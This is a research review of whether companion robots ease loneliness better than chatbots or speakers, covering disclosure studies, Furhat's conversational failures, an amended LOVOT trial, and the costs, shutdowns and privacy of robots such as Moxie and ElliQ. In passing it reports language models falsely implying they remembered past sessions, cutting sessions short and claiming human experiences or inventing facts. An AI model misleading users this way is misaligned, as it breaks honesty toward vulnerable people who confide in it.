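Students spoke more warmly about the robot, Blossom, than about the chatbot. One described Blossom as "like a friend or a pet", while a student in the chatbot group said, "There is nobody there. It's just a bot." Several in the chatbot group felt that the chatbot did not care about them. Students with the robot were also more forgiving of the language model's mistakes, although both groups used the same model.

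This is good evidence that the robot felt more like company, but it is weaker as a comparison because no student used both the robot and the chatbot. One student in the robot group said that having the robot was "essential", but had not tried the same exercises with the chatbot.

Students' behaviour did not clearly match their warmer comments. In the optional week, the chatbot group did exercises on an average of 3.7 days, the robot group on 2.1 and the worksheet group on 1.1. These differences were not significant, and they don't suggest that the robot encouraged students to continue. Students found the robot and the chatbot equally easy to use, and their conversations did not differ significantly in length (225 words with the robot and 169 with the chatbot).

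One practical advantage of the robot over a chatbot was that seeing it on a desk reminded people to do their exercises. A lonely person might also be more inclined to talk to something they can see than to open an app, but in this study the reminder did not measurably increase use.

### More feelings for the robot, fewer for the chatbot

The strongest result in the robot's favour concerns what students disclosed. Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, analysed conversations between 26 students and either a robot or a chatbot. The robot, schedule and group sizes (14 and 12) match those in the study of distress, so these are almost certainly the same students, and the two papers should count as one experiment.

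Four trained assistants read the students' replies and judged how intimate they were. They distinguished facts about a person's life, such as "I have an exam on Friday", from opinions, judgements and emotions, such as "I'm scared that I'll let my parents down", which reveals much more. They also judged whether each reply showed active engagement with the exercise.

| Share of students' replies | Robot, first day | Robot, last day | Chatbot, first day | Chatbot, last day |
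|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly intimate opinions, judgements and emotions | 27% | 42% | 20% | 12% |
| Active engagement | 84% | 90% | 79% | 69% |

Over time, students revealed more of their feelings to the robot and less to the chatbot. This finding is more convincing than the one about distress because this time the researchers tested whether the two groups changed differently. The changes differed for both intimacy (p = 0.01) and engagement (p = 0.03). The groups did not differ significantly in how much they shared facts.

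The robot's advantage grew, whereas a novelty effect would be expected to fade. This pattern also fits Laban's five-week study of Pepper, in which people's answers became longer. People might need several conversations before a robot's body affects how much they confide, which may explain why the short experiments with Nao and the Nest speaker found no difference.

The evidence is limited because the groups were small and the analysis compared only two days. Students who continued into the optional week chose when their last day would be. Those with the chatbot did more optional sessions on average, and some students said they had run out of things to discuss. If the chatbot users' last session came later, it might have been less personal simply because they had less left to talk about. The conversations were also therapy exercises, which ask people to describe their feelings. People would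 have less reason to do so in casual conversation with a robot.

Greater intimacy could be a sign of closeness, but it is not the same as feeling accompanied. Students may have told Blossom more because they trusted it, but the robot group was also more distressed at the start and may have had more to confide.

### Was it the body or the voice?

Even if students did open up more to the robot, its body may not be the reason, because the robot also spoke and the chatbot did not. A chatbot that read its replies aloud might have drawn out the same feelings, and a silent robot might not have. Kian and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that future studies add a talking chatbot or a character on a screen.

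The researchers left the chatbot silent because they thought a voice without a body might seem unnatural in an ordinary chat window. This was reasonable for making a pleasant product, but it weakened the experiment. A speaking chatbot would also be a more realistic alternative to a robot, since many people now talk aloud to chatbots.

In the large trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, giving a chatbot a voice had no significant effect on loneliness. Voice is therefore less likely to explain a difference in loneliness, but it could still explain the results of the students' study, which measured disclosure and distress. Hearing a sympathetic reply could encourage someone to say more without making them less lonely.

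Another reason not to apply the results to current devices is that the study used GPT-3.5, which later models have surpassed. In the students' conversations, it sometimes tried to end the session early and repeated the same general advice. It occasionally implied that it remembered earlier sessions, although it kept no record of them. Many students wanted it to have a real memory.

A better model would improve both devices, but perhaps not equally. If Blossom's main advantage was that people forgave its mistakes, a model that made fewer mistakes would reduce that advantage. But a robot that remembered what its owner said yesterday might seem more like a companion than a chatbot with the same memory. Neither paper can show which is more likely. Markelius and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4, but better models now exist than that one too.

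### Is anyone less lonely with the robot?

Few of these experiments measured loneliness, the outcome that matters most for the claim about companionship. Horstmann and Boußard did, and found no significant difference in loneliness between people who had talked to Nao and people who had talked to Alexa (p = 0.672). Style of speech made no significant difference either (p = 0.670).

The experiment was unlikely to find a difference in loneliness between the groups, because hardly anyone felt lonely after the conversation. With about 50 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.4 points on the five-point scale, and there was little room for one group to score that much lower than the other.

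Both devices may have relieved loneliness equally, and De Freitas's experiments with chatbots make this plausible. But Horstmann and Boußard had no control group that went without a conversation, and their volunteers may not have been lonely to begin with.

The hotel research is more favourable to robots and provides direct evidence that a robot can sometimes ease loneliness better than a speaker. Horstmann and Boußard describe an earlier paper by Nakanishi's team, from 2020, that also compared a robot with a smart speaker in a hotel room. People spoke and responded more to the robot, enjoyed the conversation more, felt more warmth and felt less lonely.

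However, this evidence only covers how guests felt during a hotel stay, and the effect might not last at home. A guest alone for one night is also in a different position from a widow who lives alone. The 2020 and 2024 papers come from largely the same researchers and describe similar comparisons, so they provide less independent support than papers from two separate teams would.

In Satake's pooled comparison, robots' apparent advantage over other talking devices was smaller than its standard error. The direct comparisons avoid one weakness of that figure, because the same researchers tested both devices on similar people. But they don't narrow the uncertainty, because the experiments were either too short to show whether the advantage is real or measured the wrong outcome.

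### Results by outcome

The answer depends on what researchers measured:

| Outcome | Robot compared with a speaker | Robot compared with a text chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Usually somewhat higher, though some people find a robot disturbing | Warmer comments about the robot, equal ratings for ease of use |
| Amount of talk | More use in hotel rooms, equal word counts in the laboratory | No significant difference |
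| Disclosure | Same themes, and a stronger sense of having disclosed in one experiment of three | More intimate over two weeks, but only the robot had a voice |
| Distress | No data | A larger fall with the robot, well within the range of chance |
| Loneliness | No difference in the laboratory, lower in a hotel room | No data |

The evidence favoring robots is strongest on how much people like them, where several teams using different robots found similar results, and weakest on loneliness. People can evidently find a robot warmer than a speaker without talking to it more, so that warmth may not eventually make them less lonely.

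A better trial is now fairly easy to design. Researchers could put the same language model, with the same voice and memory, into a robot and a smart speaker, and give them to lonely people for several months. They would measure loneliness before, during and after the trial, and record how often people used each device. To have a good chance of detecting a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations, they would need about 400 people in each group, whereas Horstmann and Boußard's experiment had 101 people altogether.

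## What do expression, touch and fluent speech each add?

People seem to find a robot more present when it responds to their touch. Expressive behaviour helps hold people's attention, but there is little evidence that it makes them less lonely. Fluent speech can make a robot better company, but a robot that talks badly may be worse company than one that doesn't talk. In one study, a robot that used a language model interrupted older people about every 40 seconds.

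These conclusions are tentative because robots usually combine several features. LOVOT is soft, warm, mobile and expressive, so someone who enjoys its company may not know which of these qualities they are responding to. Few researchers have changed one feature while keeping the others the same, and fewer still have measured loneliness.

### A body that responds to touch

Lee, Jung, Kim and Kim (2006), in *Are physically embodied social agents better than disembodied social agents?*, ran two experiments comparing a physical robot with an on-screen version of it. In one, the robot responded to touch, and people felt more social presence (the sense of being with someone) with the physical robot and rated it more favourably. In the other, the robot could not respond to touch, and people felt less social presence with the physical robot than with the on-screen version.

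One explanation is that people are inclined to touch a robot with a body and may be disappointed if it doesn't react to a pat on the head, whereas they don't expect a picture to react. However, touch differed between the two experiments rather than within one, so other differences between them may have contributed.

Lee and colleagues found that lonelier participants felt more social presence and responded more positively to a robot than other participants did. This is encouraging for companion robots, although Horstmann and Boußard later found a hint of the opposite with Nao and Alexa. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the robot made people less lonely.

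The benefit of touch could come from how the robot feels or how it reacts. LOVOT has a soft surface and a body temperature of about 37°C, according to *Impact of a Social Robot on Hospitalized Children*, but a plush toy with a heat pack inside would feel similar and cost far less. The Queensland trial of Paro came close to separating the effects of feel and reaction by comparing a working seal with a switched-off one that had the same fur. The working seal's main advantage was that residents looked at it more.

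Studies of LOVOT have not separated the effects of these features. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a pilot in which 15 single older adults became less lonely after repeated interactions with LOVOT. The pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show that LOVOT, or its warmth in particular, caused the improvement.

### Does the body have to be physical?

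A virtual body is cheaper than a robot and can follow its owner anywhere. In *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) asked 17 people who had a close relationship with an AI companion to imagine it appearing beside them through mixed-reality glasses, which add computer images to the wearer's view of a room. Twelve described their companion as a close friend and five as a romantic partner.

For three weeks, participants photographed everyday situations in which they used their companion or would have liked to. The researchers used AI to add a companion to the photographs, then interviewed participants about the results. Participants expected a visible companion to feel more present and supportive, but also more intrusive. A fixed appearance might also remove some of the companion's appeal, because users can imagine a text-only companion however they like.

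These expectations come from enthusiasts whom Chen and colleagues recruited from Reddit groups about AI companions. Nobody in the study wore the glasses or met a virtual companion. An 80-year-old who has never used a chatbot might be more pleased to see a face, or more alarmed. A figure seen through glasses also can't be touched, so it cannot provide the kind of contact that seemed to matter in Lee's experiments.

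Another possibility is to use an object that someone already loves. In *Deco*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a phone app that turns a person's own plush toy or keepsake into a digital character. The object itself gets no motors or sensors. The person can hold it, while the character on the phone talks, remembers and carries on a simulated life of its own.

Twenty-five people tried both Deco and a personalised companion that existed only on a phone. They rated Deco higher on all six measures related to companionship (p < 0.01 for each). This suggests that a body can help even if it doesn't move. But participants also found Deco's character more independent and better at remembering, and Jiang and colleagues say its independent behaviour made it seem alive. The toy may explain only part of the advantage.

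In a second study, 17 people used Deco for a week. Their well-being rose slightly (p = 0.040), but the study had no comparison group. Participants said the app also made the toy itself feel more alive.

A new robot would struggle to match these toys, because their owners already have a history with them. The nine people interviewed for Deco's design had owned their objects for one to 11 years. One object was a stuffed dog that a woman's partner had made in memory of her miniature pinscher. All nine wanted the digital version to be recognisable rather than an exact likeness, which is further evidence that a companion does not have to look realistic.

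### How a robot shows emotion

A robot can express emotion through its face, gaze, posture, movements, tone of voice and timing. LOVOT does this without words by changing the colour and pattern of its eyes, making sounds and moving towards people, according to *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities*. ElliQ has no human face, but it combines speech from a language model with light and movement (Berlinger, 2026, *Building a companion*).

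Furhat is much more like a person. A projector inside its head creates an animated face that can smile, frown, raise its eyebrows and move its lips in time with its speech. The head nods and turns to follow the user, and Furhat glances away now and then so it doesn't seem to stare.

These expressions can look more meaningful than they are. In *Between reality and delusion* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and colleagues, 2025), a Furhat robot smiled and raised its eyebrows at random while people talked. It could not match its expressions to what they were saying, because it did not analyse their words until they had finished speaking. It might smile while someone described a funeral, a mistake that a robot with a blank face would avoid.

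### How a robot estimates what its user feels

A robot can estimate someone's mood by looking for smiles or frowns through a camera, analysing the pitch and speed of the voice, or using a language model to interpret the words. Furhat estimated its users' emotions, but Irfan's team only saved the estimates for later analysis, so they did not affect what the robot said.

Smiles and laughter are unreliable signs that a conversation is going well. One participant spoke Swedish to the robot Furhat, which misinterpreted the words as the English phrase "like going to circus". The participant was confused but amused. Software that counted the amusement as enjoyment would have rated this misunderstanding as a success.

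People find it hard to judge enjoyment too. In *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)*, Irfan, Miniota and colleagues (2024) had three trained observers watch videos of 25 older adults talking to Furhat and rate their enjoyment after every exchange. The observers' ratings agreed moderately to well, but only after long discussions about how to use the scale. The paper also describes an earlier study of text conversations, in which two observers could not agree on users' satisfaction even when the only choices were high and low.

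In research on a telephone service for bus times, software learned to predict observers' ratings of callers' satisfaction, but its predictions did not match the callers' own ratings. A robot could likewise learn to tell when its user would look contented to a stranger without learning whether the user is contented.

### Expressive and flat versions of the same robot

Kory Westlund, Jeong and colleagues (2017), in *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling*, kept a robot's movements the same and changed only its voice. The robot read a picture book to 45 children with an average age of five, using a lively, emotional voice for about half of them and a flat voice, like an old text-to-speech program's, for the others.

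Children liked the two versions of the robot about equally and learned a similar number of words. But those who heard the expressive voice looked more absorbed, and their retellings were closer to the robot's story. When some of the children retold the story four to six weeks later, the expressive-voice group also told longer versions. Expression seems to have affected children's attention more than how much they liked the robot. The study was about learning, so it is only indirect evidence about companionship.

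Horstmann and Boußard found a clearer effect on liking when they gave Nao and Alexa human-like phrases, but they changed the words rather than the tone.

### The LOVOT trial that changed its question

A Chinese trial was going to provide a much better test with older people. The original plan, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Well-being(RoSEW)*, was to randomly assign 60 care-home residents to an active LOVOT, a quiet LOVOT or no robot. Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine registered it in the summer of 2025.

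The active robot would move around, approach people, make eye contact, tilt its head and answer voices with coos and beeps. The quiet one would stay still, but it would purr when someone touched it and its eyes would respond slightly to movement nearby. Residents without a robot would do staff-led activities, such as board games.

Both robots would have the same soft, warm body, so a difference in loneliness between their users would have to come from something else. The trial could not show whether movement, sound or the robot's initiative was responsible, because all three changed together. The quiet robot also still purred, so it was not completely inexpressive. With 20 people in each group, the trial would have had a good chance of detecting only a very large difference, about 0.9 standard deviations.

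The comparison between the active and quiet robots has since disappeared. Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial records, has the version from November 2025:

| | Original plan | Amended plan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 care-home residents aged 55 or over | 90 or 100 people aged 65 or over at a community centre in Fuzhou |
| Robot groups | Active LOVOT, quiet LOVOT | Personalised LOVOT, standard LOVOT |
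| Group without a robot | Activities led by staff | Usual services and individual visits |
| Time with the robot | 20–30 minutes, five days a week for a month | 20 minutes, twice a week for eight weeks |
| Main difference between the robots | Movement, sound and initiative | Personal settings and what staff say about the robot |

In the amended trial, people in the personalised group take part in a "co-design ceremony" and choose LOVOT's voice and eyes. At later sessions, a health worker tells them that the robot remembers them and encourages them to give it a new "memory". People in the standard group get a LOVOT with fixed settings, which the health worker describes in neutral terms. The robots in both groups behave in an outgoing way.

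The amended trial could therefore show whether a personal ritual and a story about a robot make it better company. That would be useful because changing how staff introduce a robot would be cheaper than building a more expressive one. But the trial would not show what expression adds. If the personalised group does better, the health worker's warmer manner might be the reason.

It is hard to tell how far the original trial got. BiotechHunter's early copy of the record, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Well-being (RoSEW)*, gives a start date of 1 August 2025, but the amended version gives 6 May, more than two months before the first registration. The official title of Tundra Space's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)* still refers to residents of long-term care, although the trial now recruits at a community centre.

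No results seem to have appeared. The trial was due to finish on 1 April 2026, but the public records date from November 2025, and the abstract by Chang and colleagues describes only the plan. When results come out, it will matter which comparison they report, because changing the main comparison after a trial has started makes a favourable result less convincing, even if there are good practical reasons for the change.

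### From hearing to reply

Older talking robots mostly followed a script or had a hidden operator. A script's writers can check every line in advance, but the robot soon has no suitable reply when someone changes the subject. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* argues that neither scripts nor hidden operators are practical for daily life at home. A language model can respond to almost any subject because it writes each reply afresh, based on its instructions and the conversation so far.

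The model is only one part of a talking robot, however. Irfan and colleagues connected Furhat to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that later ones have far surpassed. Each exchange went through several steps, and each could go wrong:

| Step | What the robot did | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Listening | Waited for 1.2 seconds of silence, or stopped after 30 seconds | It cut off people who paused or talked for a long time |
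| Recognising speech | Turned the recording into text | It misheard names and foreign words |
| Writing a reply | Sent the conversation and its instructions to GPT-3.5, which took two to three seconds | The reply was late, empty or repetitive |
| Speaking | Read the reply aloud and moved its lips | It could not hear anyone who spoke at the same time |
| Remembering | Saved a summary of what it had learned after the conversation | Details could be lost, and subjects from one person's conversation came up in another's |

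In the team's first study, in autumn 2022, six Swedish-speaking people aged 66 to 86 each talked to the robot in English for about nine minutes, on any topic they liked.

### Interruptions and awkward silences

The robot interrupted each person 14 times on average, or once every 40 seconds. It asked one man what he liked. When he said "Hmm" and paused to think, the robot stopped listening, so it missed his answer, "sports", and told him that it was just trying to get to know him better.

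The delay before a reply caused more trouble. After someone stopped speaking, the robot waited 1.2 seconds to be sure they had finished, then took another two or three seconds to answer. In conversation, a silence of three or four seconds suggests that the other person has nothing to say. People filled it by talking again, but the robot was no longer listening and spoke over them, answering what they had said earlier.

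A robot that waits longer before replying will interrupt less, but its silences will be longer, so designers cannot easily fix both problems at once. Irfan's team increased the wait to 1.8 seconds for their next study, which made the total delay about four or five seconds. They also had the robot look away while preparing a reply, as people do when they think, and added a red light to show when it was not listening.

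Faster models and end-to-end speech models like the one Fu and colleagues used would both shorten the delay. But a robot without a push-to-talk button would still have to detect when someone had finished speaking. This may be harder with older people, who tend to speak more slowly and pause more often.

### Mishearing and repetition

The robot misheard people about four times per conversation, less often than it interrupted them, but it could not recover from its mistakes. When one woman said she read a lot and liked picking berries, the software heard something about "locks", and the robot asked her to explain what locks were. She talked about berries, it asked about locks again, and she eventually asked, "Do you want me to explain how to pick berries, or?"

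A person would have realised that "locks" made no sense and asked her to repeat the word. The language model received only the text, so it treated the mistake as something she had said. A newer model might infer that the text was wrong, and a system that processes sound directly would have more information than the text alone.

The robot also repeated itself, giving exactly the same reply 72 times across six conversations. One man's conversation contained 47 of these repeats, which raised the average to 12 per conversation, while the other five people heard about five each. The robot told him 12 times in a row that it loved swimming in the sea too, until the researchers restarted it. It then asked him the same set of questions twice. He kept rephrasing his answers and never asked for help.

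This kind of repetition was probably a weakness of the early model and should be rarer now. But the man was patient with it, and he may have kept talking out of politeness rather than enjoyment. This is a reason to be careful with studies that measure how long people talk to a robot.

### Shallow talk and lost memory

Four of the six people found the conversation superficial. The robot asked about their favourite books, films and hobbies, said it liked the same things, and moved on. One woman said she would be "very annoyed to have such an idiot robot at home". She wanted to discuss winners of the Nobel Prize in literature with someone who had read a few thousand books. Others wanted the robot to ask how they felt, or to give an opinion of its own.

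Memory might help with this, and all six participants wanted the robot to learn from their conversations. One man gave the example of a robot that knew he had planned to see a film and asked what he thought of it. A woman added that the robot could remind people of things they had begun to forget.

GPT-3.5 could take in only about 3,000 words at a time, including its instructions, so it could not reread weeks of conversation before each reply. Furhat therefore saved a short list of facts about each person. Such a list might record that someone likes jazz but leave out that she stopped listening to it when her husband died. Current models can take in much more text, but a companion that lasts for years will still have to select which details matter.

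### Are newer conversational robots better?

The first Furhat study was a harsh test because its six participants had to speak English, a foreign language for them, to an early model. Four said they needed to talk to it in Swedish, and one woman gave up after four minutes because of her English. In March 2023, Irfan's team tried again with 28 older people, who each talked to an improved robot in Swedish for seven minutes. The new version had a more caring personality and used a newer version of GPT-3.5.

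The problems Irfan and colleagues found over the two studies still included interruptions, slow replies, shallow conversation, invented facts and outdated information. They also describe another team's test of a robot called QT, which used an earlier language model, GPT-3. Most of its seven older users enjoyed talking to it and felt comfortable, but three did not want one at home.

More recent research suggests that some of these complaints persist. *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026) combined group sessions with home trials, involving 17 older people in London and eight patients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka. Participants saw the appeal of a robot companion but were concerned about delays, turn-taking and the depth of conversation. The study examined whether people found the robot acceptable, not whether it made them less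 lonely.

### When a person supplies the conversation

One way to estimate what better speech would add to a robot is to have a human operator speak through it. Nakanishi, Hazama and colleagues (2025) did this with a robot placed in hotel rooms in *Exploring Interactive Services by Hotel Room Social Robots*. Software changed the operator's voice into a synthetic one, so that the robot appeared to work by itself.

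Hotel guests rated the human-operated robot higher than the team's latest automatic version for warmth, competence and enjoyment, and were more willing to use and recommend it. The operators of BOCCO emo in Tokyo may have helped partly because participants knew that a person was listening. The hotel guests were not supposed to know about the operator, so their higher ratings are more likely to reflect the conversation itself.

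Nakanishi and colleagues concluded that, to converse well, a robot needs to notice what a guest is doing and know about a wide range of subjects, as well as speak fluently. They also thought it should have a more equal relationship with the guest, rather than act only as a servant. A language model can help with the range of subjects, but a robot needs cameras and other sensors to notice, for example, that someone has just come in from the rain.

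This comparison tests more than speech, because an operator can also judge when to speak and when to leave a tired guest alone. It took place over a hotel stay and did not report loneliness. Current language models may have closed some of the gap. Still, the result shows that the automatic robot's conversation had a good deal of room to improve, and improving it may be a better use of money than building a more elaborate body.

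### Comfort without conversation

A robot can provide company without speech. Paro, a robot seal that does not speak, comforted some care-home residents, and LOVOT cannot hold a conversation either. These robots avoid most of the failures that annoyed Furhat's users, because people don't expect a robot seal to remember a film or have views on jazz.

A robot can even talk without understanding anything. In *Say what you want, I'm not listening!*, González, Geiskkovitch and Young (2023) designed a robot that encourages people to reflect on their lives but does not process what they say. Its approach comes from psychotherapy, where a simple prompt can be enough to help someone continue. The robot needs no internet connection, and it can't mistake one word for another because it doesn't try to recognise speech.

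This was a proof of concept and does not show that such a robot relieves loneliness. The robot might help someone think aloud, but it would be a poor companion for a person who wants an answer, and it could mislead users who assume it is listening. Still, the design suggests that some of the benefit of talking to a robot may come from putting one's thoughts into words, as it may have for the people who confided in Pepper over Zoom.

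### Do older people want a companion that seems human?

Expression and fluent speech may also put some people off if they make a machine seem more human. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) describes a Singapore University of Technology and Design study in which 140 adults aged 60 to 89 tried Ami Chat, a chatbot that speaks and listens. Ami Chat uses a language model and appears on screen as a cartoon of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman.

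People were more inclined to use Ami Chat if they felt confident with the technology, found its responses genuine, and felt that talking to it was like a two-way conversation with a friend. But those who saw it as more human-like were less inclined to use it. Yow Wei Quin, who led the study, suggested that people may want a chatbot to be good at conversation without posing as a person.

The evidence does not fully support the headline. Everyone used the same chatbot, so nobody chose between one that pretended to be human and one that did not. People who already disliked the idea of an AI companion may have been quicker to find this one unsettlingly human. Seeming human, genuine and friendly also overlap a lot. If the analysis considered them together, as is common, the result would mean only that seeming human put people off among those who found the chatbot equally genuine and friendly.

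The study also measured only whether people intended to use a chatbot, not whether they went on to use it or became less lonely. Ami Chat has no body, and a robot's movements and touch might change how people react. Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than 'human'* draws lessons for designers of AI companions in general, but the study is stronger evidence about Ami Chat than about other companions.

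Furhat's users seem to have wanted the opposite. They complained that it had no favourite book and would not say what jazz it liked, and four of the six asked it personal questions, such as where it went when it was out in nature. Irfan's team thought conversation would be less natural if the robot kept reminding users that it was an AI with no preferences or feelings, as ChatGPT did. They chose a model without these reminders, and the robot told one man that it would "definitely try to visit Africa one day".

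These findings may be compatible. Furhat's users wanted a partner who contributed to the conversation, and Ami Chat's users valued this too. A robot could contribute by recommending a novel and explaining why it is good, without inventing a holiday or a childhood. Researchers could test this by giving lonely people the same robot in two versions, one that claims human experiences and one that is open about being a machine but contributes just as much.

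## What can a companion robot cost its user?

A companion robot costs far more than a smart speaker or a chatbot, and it may stop working if its maker goes out of business. Its privacy risks are serious, but other talking devices share most of them. Critics also argue that robots comfort people by deceiving them and will replace human visitors. The deception argument is weak for adults who know they are talking to a machine, but stronger for young children and people with dementia. Nobody knows whether robots reduce visits, because hardly anyone has counted how many visits users get.

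### Money and staff time

Intuition Robotics leases its tabletop robot ElliQ to Americans instead of selling it. ElliQ's website lists three plans, on top of a one-off fee of $249:

| Plan | Monthly rate | Due at the start, including the fee | Total over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | $39 | $1,185 | $1,185 |
| One year | $49 | $837 | $1,425 |
| Monthly | $59 | $308 | $1,665 |

The lowest rate requires paying for two years in advance, which is risky for someone in their late eighties. The plan then renews for another two years. Prices have also risen since Fortune (2023) reported a monthly fee of $30.

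A basic smart speaker usually costs less than $100 and needs no subscription for everyday requests. The best-known chatbots have free versions for anyone who already owns a phone. ElliQ's fee, however, includes repairs and customer support, which help people who can't fix a device themselves. In an interview reported in *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Assaf Gad, chief strategy officer of ElliQ's maker, also argues that its reminders to exercise and take medicine can help people stay in their own homes for longer. Even a short delay in moving to a nursing home could save enough to cover the fee, but a trial would be needed to show that ElliQ causes such a delay.

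Many users pay nothing. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* reports that public agencies in New York, Florida, Michigan, Wisconsin, Washington state and Maryland give ElliQ to older people as part of a pilot project. If the public funding stops, a user may have to pay up to $59 a month or give up a companion they have had for several years.

In a care home, staff time may cost more than the machine. Paro's sessions in Auckland needed staff to lead them, BOCCO emo needed operators, and Huggable needed two specialists. Robots that work by themselves need less help. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* describes five women aged 85 to 90, with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis, who used a small talking robot for 18 months with minimal support. Gad says the biggest obstacle to setting up ElliQ is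 often remembering the Wi-Fi password, which is also needed to set up a smart speaker.

### Jibo and the robots that failed with it

Jibo, the robot that later coached MIT students, was an early sign that a companion could disappear. It cost about $900, and its maker had raised $73 million in venture capital after a successful crowdfunding campaign, according to *Jibo's goodbye* (Meekins, 2019). *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart* (Zeus News) reports that the company laid off staff within months of the launch, replaced its chief executive in January 2018, and closed that November, selling its assets to an investment firm.

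In March 2019, Jibo robots told their owners that the servers would be switched off. *Goodnight, Sweet Bot* quotes a farewell letter from one owner, Maddy: "Thank you for being my friend." Jibo seems to have been revived later, but an editor's note to DeGeurin's *‘I love you… goodbye’* (2024) links to a blog post announcing that it was "dead (again)".

Two other makers of home robots, Anki and the company behind Kuri, also failed within about a year of Jibo. IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri* describes the three robots as among the most viable contenders in the market.

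### The closure of Moxie's maker

Moxie was a blue robot about a foot tall, with large green eyes and the voice of a boy of about eight. Its maker, Embodied, designed it to teach children skills such as taking turns and managing their emotions. According to *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), it had reached tens of thousands of American families since 2020. Children aged 5 to 10 began with "missions" in which they and the robot got to know each other. Moxie then told jokes, played games and chatted with them about their interests and feelings.

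All of this required a constant connection to Embodied's servers. In December 2024 the company announced that it was closing and every Moxie would stop working, probably within days. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) quotes the company as saying that a lead investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute. Families had paid $799 for the robot, but Embodied offered refunds only for purchases made in the previous 30 days, according to Latin Times (2024). The company sent parents a letter to help them explain the news. Some parents posted videos of children sobbing and pleading for someone to save their friend.

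Former members of Embodied's technical team then created OpenMoxie, a program that lets a family's own computer replace the company's servers. OSnews reported that the source code would be public. In its *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied told owners to install a final update on the robot and set up the program at home. The company's servers would close by 30 January, and a Moxie would then need both the update and the program to keep working. Embodied had no support staff left, so it referred people to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video. It did not guarantee that the robot would work or be secure.

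Yang and colleagues call OpenMoxie damage control because it came at the last minute and was too technical for most families. This seems harsh on the engineers, who gave families a chance to keep using the robot when the company could have offered nothing. But the criticism of Embodied is fair. A company that sells companion robots for children can prepare for its own failure, for example by making basic functions work offline or setting aside money to keep the servers running for a while. It is unclear how many families got OpenMoxie to work.

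Smart speakers also depend on their makers' servers. A large company such as Amazon is less likely to run out of money than a start-up, although it can still drop a product. Chatbots are as vulnerable as robots to their maker failing or dropping the product, and an update can also change a chatbot's personality overnight.

### How much does losing a robot hurt?

The Moxie videos show that some children were very upset, but not how many or for how long. Yang and colleagues chose four clips because they showed distress, combined them into a four-minute film, and asked 72 American adults who was responsible. Participants most often blamed the company, though many also blamed parents for allowing such a strong attachment. They were almost evenly split on whether a robot's service should have to continue after its maker closes, and many were unsure. Opponents asked who would pay a bankrupt company's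 bills. None of this measures the harm to children, since the researchers did not survey the families who lost a Moxie.

The best evidence on taking a companion robot away comes from *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who already had Qrobot, a talking desktop robot shaped like a penguin. The researchers randomly chose half of the families to put it out of sight for eight weeks. Some children asked for it at first, but parents reported no lasting distress, and one said their child had adapted "after about a week".

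Anxiety scores from a parent questionnaire barely changed among children who lost the robot (40.4 to 40.2) and fell among those who kept it (37.8 to 32.6). Removal seems to have deprived the children of some relief from anxiety without making them more anxious than before. But they had owned the robot for three months at most, their parents had advice on how to respond, and they could have it back later. By contrast, a child could have had Moxie for four years, and its owners had only days to prepare for losing it.

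Older people react differently to losing a robot. *Living with a robot at home* quotes a Canadian resident who used one for video visits: "I have a friend and he left." Another resident didn't mind because he could still call his family on his bedside phone. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a field study with older adults, attachment was mostly low to medium and did not grow over time, but two participants were highly attached from the start and remained so. A care home that removes a robot may therefore see little distress on average but still need to look after one or two grieving residents.

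A robot's use can also end less painfully. In *The robot that stayed*, Yang and colleagues report that 18 of 19 families kept a reading robot after their children had outgrown it. Families kept charging the robot or put it on display, and one child said "he's like my brother". Unlike Moxie's owners, these families could decide when to stop using their robot.

People also grieve for chatbots. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) notes that many users have shown distress when companies closed or altered companion apps. Yang and colleagues argue that bonds with physical robots are deeper. This is plausible, but a fair test would have to compare people who had used a robot or a chatbot for the same length of time. Owners probably grieve less for smart speakers, since many treat them as tools.

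### Who hears what people say at home?

A companion robot encourages people to talk about themselves at home, where they are least guarded. According to ElliQ's website, the robot listens only when it hears its name. But its microphone, like a smart speaker's, has to pick up other sounds to detect its name. ElliQ can also light up and speak when someone enters the room, so it must sense people who have not spoken to it.

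Gad told Quiroz-Gutierrez that users can ask ElliQ to forget details or have the company delete their data. He added that the company encrypts the data, keeps identifying details separate and will never sell it. These are the company's own assurances, and they may not outlast it. When a robot's maker fails, another firm may buy its assets, as happened with Jibo, and those assets could include customers' records.

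A privacy promise can also cover less than it seems to. Embodied said in *Social and Emotional Skills Training with Embodied Moxie* (2020) that raw video never left the robot. The promise did not cover speech, and Moxie later relied on an AI system on remote servers to hold conversations. Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot* points out that the company's privacy policy asked parents to teach children "to never provide personal information" without permission. Children would find this hard to follow with a robot that asks how they feel.

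Sharing information can also protect the user. Dor Skuler, co-founder of Intuition Robotics, told AARP about a woman who kept telling ElliQ that she felt unwell. With her permission, the robot alerted her contact person, and a hospital treated her for an infection that had turned into sepsis. This is the company's own account of one case, but it explains why some families would accept less privacy.

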